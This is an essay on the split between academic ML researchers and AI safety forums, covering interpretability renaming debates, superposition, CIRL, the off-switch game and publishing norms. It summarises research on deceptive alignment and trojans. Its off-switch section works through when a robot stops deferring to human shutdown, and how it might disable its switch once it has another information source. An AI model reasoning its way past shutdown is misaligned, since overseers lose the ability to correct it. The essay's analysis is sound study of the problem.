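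To explain a network mechanistically, in terms of its circuits, a researcher proposes a program that the network might be running and then tests the proposal. Casper argued that proposing the program is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification, or like translating between programming languages. Computer scientists have long known that both are hard. He thought researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing networks so simple that a person could guess the program.

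One commenter thought the comparison was possible but far from obvious, called "reinventing" much too strong a word, and added that toy problems have often led to theories that solve real ones. Another pointed out that people working on circuits had long compared their task to recovering source code from compiled software. Casper answered that they had drawn the analogy without taking any methods from it. Filan objected that someone studying a network can see all its weights, while program synthesis starts from only a description of the task. Casper agreed that seeing the weights should help in practice. Casper's point is best read as a forecast about which approaches will scale, and it could be correct even if nobody had repeated earlier work.

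Casper also described detecting deceptive alignment as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans. A deceptively aligned system hides its bad goals until it can act on them. A trojan is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model, often through its training data, so that a rare trigger produces bad behaviour. A commenter called the comparison a big stretch, because deception depends on how a system reasons and may not make it behave very differently. In the interview, Casper defined deceptive alignment broadly, as misbehaviour that appears only on unusual inputs which testers are unlikely to find. That definition makes the two problems nearly the same, but it leaves out the reasoning that the commenter cared about. Casper also said that many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans.

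A commenter suggested that causal scrubbing, a method that safety researchers published in 2022, might be another rediscovery, but had not looked closely. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had been publishing since 2020 on causal abstraction, which has a similar purpose. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by replacing the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network still behaves the same way. Causal abstraction tests whether the parts of a simple model have the same causal effects as the corresponding parts of a network.

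Someone else objected to the whole post, arguing that reframing known ideas is valuable. Casper, who posts as scasper, replied that he had "no arguments with the existence of productive reframing" but did not think it reliably good. He believed that the new vocabulary for mixed neurons had caused confusion and isolated people from one another. In the interview, he also gave a good example of useful reframing. Computer scientists, he said, learned more from having both Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two ways of defining computation, than they would have from either alone. But Alan Turing proved the two equivalent within months, so everyone could use results from both, and a second vocabulary is much less useful when nobody makes that connection.

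### Two groups studying language models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explained how such a separation arose. Researchers in natural language processing began analysing the insides of language models around 2016. They started a dedicated workshop in 2018, and their main conference added a track for the subject in 2020. They trained probes, examined single neurons and studied which words a model attends to.

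Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer. His approach was new in computer vision. His group moved to language models in 2021, and other safety researchers followed. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that applying the same goals and methods to language models continued existing work.

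Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. As a result, many language researchers didn't know the newcomers existed. Once the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, language researchers complained on social media that the group was rediscovering old tools. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

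Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older group, and the complaints they quote are mostly single posts, but they also give a case that readers can check, the credit for activation patching. This technique copies part of a network's activity from one run into another to see what changes. In his popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited it to a 2022 paper, though two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. People who follow that credit will look for the technique's origins in the wrong place. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with real discoveries. Earlier researchers had described predictable attention heads (the parts of a language model that draw information from previous words) one at a time, while the newcomers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

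Their history poses a problem for both sides of the advice debate. They note that popular tutorials in mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who read everything on a list based on these tutorials would still miss the earlier work, so reading first prevents repetition only if the list includes the other group's papers.

### The same faults in academic machine learning

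Blaming the forums for renaming and repetition requires knowing how common these are elsewhere. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four faults in machine learning as a whole: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. They took examples from their own papers and from researchers they admired.

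Several of Lipton and Steinhardt's cases resemble Casper's. "Deconvolution" already meant reversing a mathematical operation called convolution when deep learning researchers began using it for something else. In another case, later researchers found that a series of published improvements in language modelling had come from better tuning, and that a design hardly changed since 1997 did best when tuned the same way. Peer reviewers had accepted these papers. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that reviewers prized technical novelty and that the fast-growing field had too few experienced reviewers. They also thought that authors who don't know the existing terms are more likely to redefine them.

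One example in their paper is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which they fault for putting "intelligence" and "optimization power" into an equation as if each were a single number. The paper is not about the forums, but a forum commenter later cited it and predicted that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would soon reproduce many of the same faults. The commenter reasoned that the forums had no established standards of rigour and rewarded people for inventing terminology, but granted that most members cared too much about the problem to publish only for their careers.

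The prediction may have been right, but Lipton and Steinhardt's examples make it hard to treat renaming as a habit peculiar to forums. The two literatures also share authors. Steinhardt co-wrote the contrast-consistent search paper that Casper criticised.

### Interpretability since 2023

The separation has narrowed. In 2025 Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues from both groups published a review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their co-authors include Casper and Nanda, as well as Geiger and other academics such as David Bau and Mor Geva. A newcomer who starts with the review will encounter both literatures.

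Researchers have also begun to doubt superposition, the idea that Casper accused the community of renaming. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the original evidence for it. He and Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, and he knows of no second published example. In early checks of one language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job.

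Not everyone accepts his conclusion. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes Potts as calling the essay little more than a hunch, while Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Two months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), still treated superposition as a main obstacle to reading a network's weights.

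In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supported part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one adds the name "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

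Cammarata seems to have changed his mind after going back to old networks with better tools and watching how neurons developed during training, rather than because of the entanglement literature. But he says his replacement theory, in which a neuron's job expands into related ones, first appeared in a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he had worked on.

Casper's call for practical research has held up better than his charge that researchers were renaming existing ideas. He also predicted that people would not get much further by working out mechanisms by hand. In December 2025 Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose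 team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Casper wanted this kind of change, but it doesn't confirm his forecast, because Lindsey's reasons, such as the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems, were unrelated to program synthesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to describe neurons and then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. This automates part of the step Casper considered hardest, though describing one neuron achieves much less than writing a program for a whole network.

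Researchers who had read the program synthesis textbooks might have expected less from working out mechanisms by hand. They might have gone ahead anyway, since, as Casper admitted, the existing methods for extracting programs from networks had not scaled either. The overlaps he found show that more reading would have turned up earlier work, but they don't show how much faster the research would have gone. Elhage's group probably knew about lateral inhibition and still thought softmax linear units were worth building. To estimate the time lost, someone would have to compare similar projects by people who had and hadn't read the older papers, and subtract the months spent reading.

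## What academics and forum members say about each other's work

A few researchers have published in academic venues and spent years arguing with forum members, and some have described the experience. The most detailed account comes from a public Twitter argument between Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies alignment at MIT, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. They argued mainly about how forum members had treated CIRL. The argument lasted several days, and a LessWrong member later collected it on the site. It probably took place in 2025, since one participant placed it about two years after GPT-4's release.

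### How CIRL works

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for alignment, where a robot infers a person's goals only by watching them. If the robot adopts the desires of an owner who wants coffee, it will end up wanting coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have coffee. It will also learn less than it could, because a person who makes coffee efficiently isn't trying to teach anyone.

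They therefore modelled alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone adding these as separate goals.

In their example, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each loses the human 0.02 at first but raises the total by about 4.

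### The off-switch game

Later that year, in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot built on this idea would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose a good action is worth +1 to the human and a bad one −1, and the human knows which it is. The human will then allow a good action and block a bad one, so a robot that is 60% confident that the action is good gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average by deferring.

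| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The robot's gain from deferring equals its own estimate of the chance that it is wrong, so it benefits from oversight only when it is uncertain.

Forum critics focused on how the gain from deferring to people shrinks as a robot learns what they want. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, a problem the critics call fully updated deference. This does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose it is 99% confident about actions that are good only 60% of the time. Deferring would be worth 0.4 more than acting, but the robot would calculate a gain of only 0.01, so even a small loss from waiting would lead it to act.

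The human may also choose wrongly. If this happens with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 − e in the first case and 0.99 − e in the second. The 60% robot should therefore defer unless the human errs more than 40% of the time, and the 99% robot unless the human errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more detailed model of human error and gave the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the toddler example shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

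Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with too little confidence is not much use. In the conclusion of their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also raised a point close to the critics' objection. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

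### A language or a solution?

Hadfield-Menell said he offered CIRL as a language for stating alignment problems precisely and comparing proposed solutions, and never called it a solution. Yet for ten years, he said, people from LessWrong had come to his lab and approached him at conferences to convince him it wasn't one. He wished they had agreed that uncertainty about goals was important but insufficient, and then worked on it.

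Habryka answered that forum members had not ignored CIRL. They had written over 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it, and he had spent more than 50 hours on it himself. He said they were mostly responding to Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, who had promoted CIRL as the framework people should use to develop AI and had not answered their objections. Hadfield-Menell had never explained on LessWrong that he saw CIRL differently. Hadfield-Menell replied that people should judge a paper by the claims in it, while Habryka thought it normal to consider everything its authors say about it.

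The papers partly support each of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered CIRL as a "formal definition" of the problem and warned that the best joint plans addressed only part of it. But they also derived an algorithm and ended by saying that "the best solution" was to design machines that provably converge to the right purpose. A reader could reasonably take that as a plan for solving alignment.

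Habryka also cited a statement from Russell or a colleague that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about their objective. This is true in the paper's game when the human never errs, but an uncertain robot may still prefer to act when the human does err, so the statement is broader than the paper's result.

But some critics were responding to the research itself. Hadfield-Menell said that Ryan Carey had presented a 2018 workshop paper as allowing for robots with a wrong model of human preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli had already studied such robots in a 2017 paper, which Carey cited. If this description is fair, Carey had found the earlier work but misjudged what was in it, and a longer reading list would not have prevented that.

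Lawrence Chan, who did his doctorate at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, agreed partly with both sides. He said Hadfield-Menell had explained the "language" reading to him in person from about 2017, and Rohin Shah had published it on the forum, writing that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint". But Chan agreed that Russell had presented CIRL differently and that Hadfield-Menell had not tried to explain himself on LessWrong. He thought forum members had discussed CIRL a great deal but not very charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper.

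He added that academic reviewers had made the same mistake, harshly criticising one paper because they mistook a framework for an algorithm. He saw the confusion inside Russell's own centre too, describing *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as closer to treating CIRL as an algorithm. The paper reports that researchers could now "solve larger, non-trivial CIRL games", but that aligning AI with human values in the real world was still far off.

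### Did talking help?

Talking in person sometimes helped. Hadfield-Menell said that people he spoke to face to face often came to agree with him eventually. During the argument, Habryka spent an evening discussing the off-switch paper with Daniel Filan, who knew both communities and had also worked at Russell's centre, and noticed something in the paper that he had missed. That evening seems to have helped Habryka more than several days on Twitter. He then wrote a long message conceding that the use Hadfield-Menell intended for CIRL had received little attention, and that this was sad. Hadfield-Menell, by then exhausted, did not read past its opening point about academic norms.

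Chan estimated that the discussion would have improved substantially if someone like him had spent about 25 hours using CIRL to analyse the alignment proposals that forum members cared about. Habryka made a similar guess. The work would have taken far less time than the ten years of repeated arguments, though neither thought Hadfield-Menell was obliged to do it.

Michael Cohen, another academic, complained that forum members had said little about his paper, in which he designed an AI agent and proved that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. He said that they looked for reasons to dismiss the agent, such as the amount of computation it would need, without asking whether anyone could solve those problems. He suspected that they did not want to become less pessimistic. Habryka thought the paper got little attention because it was very dense, as Cohen had warned when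 he posted it, and said that equally dense papers with gloomier conclusions were also neglected. He offered to try writing a more approachable version. Habryka's explanation is at least as plausible as Cohen's, but nobody compared how much attention dense papers with hopeful and gloomy conclusions had received.

Jan Kulveit thought people were arguing about different groups. He distinguished LessWrong's active users as a whole, who disagree about a lot, from an older core close to MIRI and a crowd that defers to that core. He thought Hadfield-Menell's criticisms applied mostly to the crowd and hardly at all to the users as a whole.

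These accounts don't show how common such experiences are. The speakers chose to take part, and most were defending their own research or, in Habryka's case, his own site. An academic who had posted on LessWrong and enjoyed it had less reason to take part. Hadfield-Menell began with the story of an economist who had given up on alignment after a bad reception, but would not name him, so nobody could read the comments and judge them. Hadfield-Menell guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers would have an experience like his own.

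### Why some researchers don't publish in academic venues

David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, has described how people who stay out of academia see the same divide. In *Publish or perish* (2023), he recounted telling some of them to submit their work to machine learning venues. They first replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, then that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger concluded that funders should require work that outsiders can read. He added, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from competition, since people who want to enter the area have to come and talk to them.

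Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post for free, and that people who publish only on a forum get less credit for their ideas. One thought that preparing conference papers could halve some researchers' useful work. Another, who writes for both audiences, replied that reviewers would quickly demolish some of what forum authors regard as progress, because it duplicates research those authors have never heard of. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a former neuroscientist preferred the forum because responses came faster than peer review. Someone in mainstream machine learning often found LessWrong research harder to understand than academic papers.

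Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers have built a separate community with its own training, funding and publishing, whose members often share offices, friends and donors. According to the article, this lets them work quickly, but a few ideas come to dominate and get too little outside scrutiny. One researcher who had been hiring told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. The article also criticises academic peer review as slow and increasingly dependent on reviewers who hand their work to ChatGPT.

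Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving therefore funds much of the community that the article criticises, as the article discloses. The article's evidence is weaker than it looks. It presents Krueger's three reasons as what researchers "tend to list", but Krueger had called his post a "stylized recounting of a few conversations". Its claim that the community reinvents earlier work relies partly on Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of interpretability.

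In *An alignment journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal positioned between academia and the forums. It is for theoretical work that needs more checking than a blog post gets but does not suit machine learning conferences. They planned to pay reviewers and have them write a guide to each accepted paper. A commenter remarked that the announcement seemed to address LessWrong readers, with phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". A member of the team replied that they tended to talk that way and promised to work on it.

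### The case for separate concepts

Other researchers think that alignment has suffered from too much contact with academia. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) argues that people damaged alignment ideas by translating them for machine learning researchers too early. The post is apparently by Richard Ngo, since its author recalls working at OpenAI and describes a paper that Ngo led as their own.

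An ontology here is the set of basic concepts a field uses to describe its subject. In 2010s machine learning, designers gave an agent its goals through a reward function, so even the idea of telling an AI what to do in plain language did not fit the field's ontology. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, did not fit either. Both ideas now describe language models well, and Ngo thinks machine learning researchers have adopted them without rethinking their existing concepts.

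Ngo argues that alignment researchers wasted time translating their ideas into machine learning terms and sometimes confused themselves. One example is "goal misgeneralization", which refers to a system learning a goal its designers did not intend. The term implies that the system missed the correct way to generalise from its training, but Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that nobody has defined "correct". Ngo would have kept such ideas separate from machine learning for longer. This resembles the worry about anchoring, applied to a whole field. Ngo grants that academics are good at making alignment researchers more precise and grounding them in the existing literature.

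Ngo's examples support only part of this argument. In research on weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Ngo thinks the project is unpromising because it relies on machine learning concepts. A commenter agreed that its framing was meant to attract machine learning researchers, and said that this had not worked. But nobody tried the same project with different concepts, so it may have disappointed for other reasons.

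Ngo says in a footnote that training models to follow instructions introduced the concept of a persona, which belonged to neither field. Plain-language instructions therefore don't clearly favor alignment's vocabulary either.

Out-of-context reasoning is an example that favours translating alignment ideas into machine learning terms. Owain Evans uses the term for a model's use of facts that it learned in training and that aren't in its prompt. The concept makes part of situational awareness testable, and Ngo concedes that machine learning terms seem to have helped Evans and others do interesting experiments. People developed the idea before translating it, so the example is consistent with sheltering new ideas for a while, but it counts against keeping the two vocabularies apart permanently.

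Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) restated a worry about machines with the wrong purpose in terms of game theory. Forum critics thought it left out the hardest part of alignment, but because the off-switch game is mathematical, anyone can calculate how fast a robot's reason to defer to a human disappears as it grows more confident about what the human wants.
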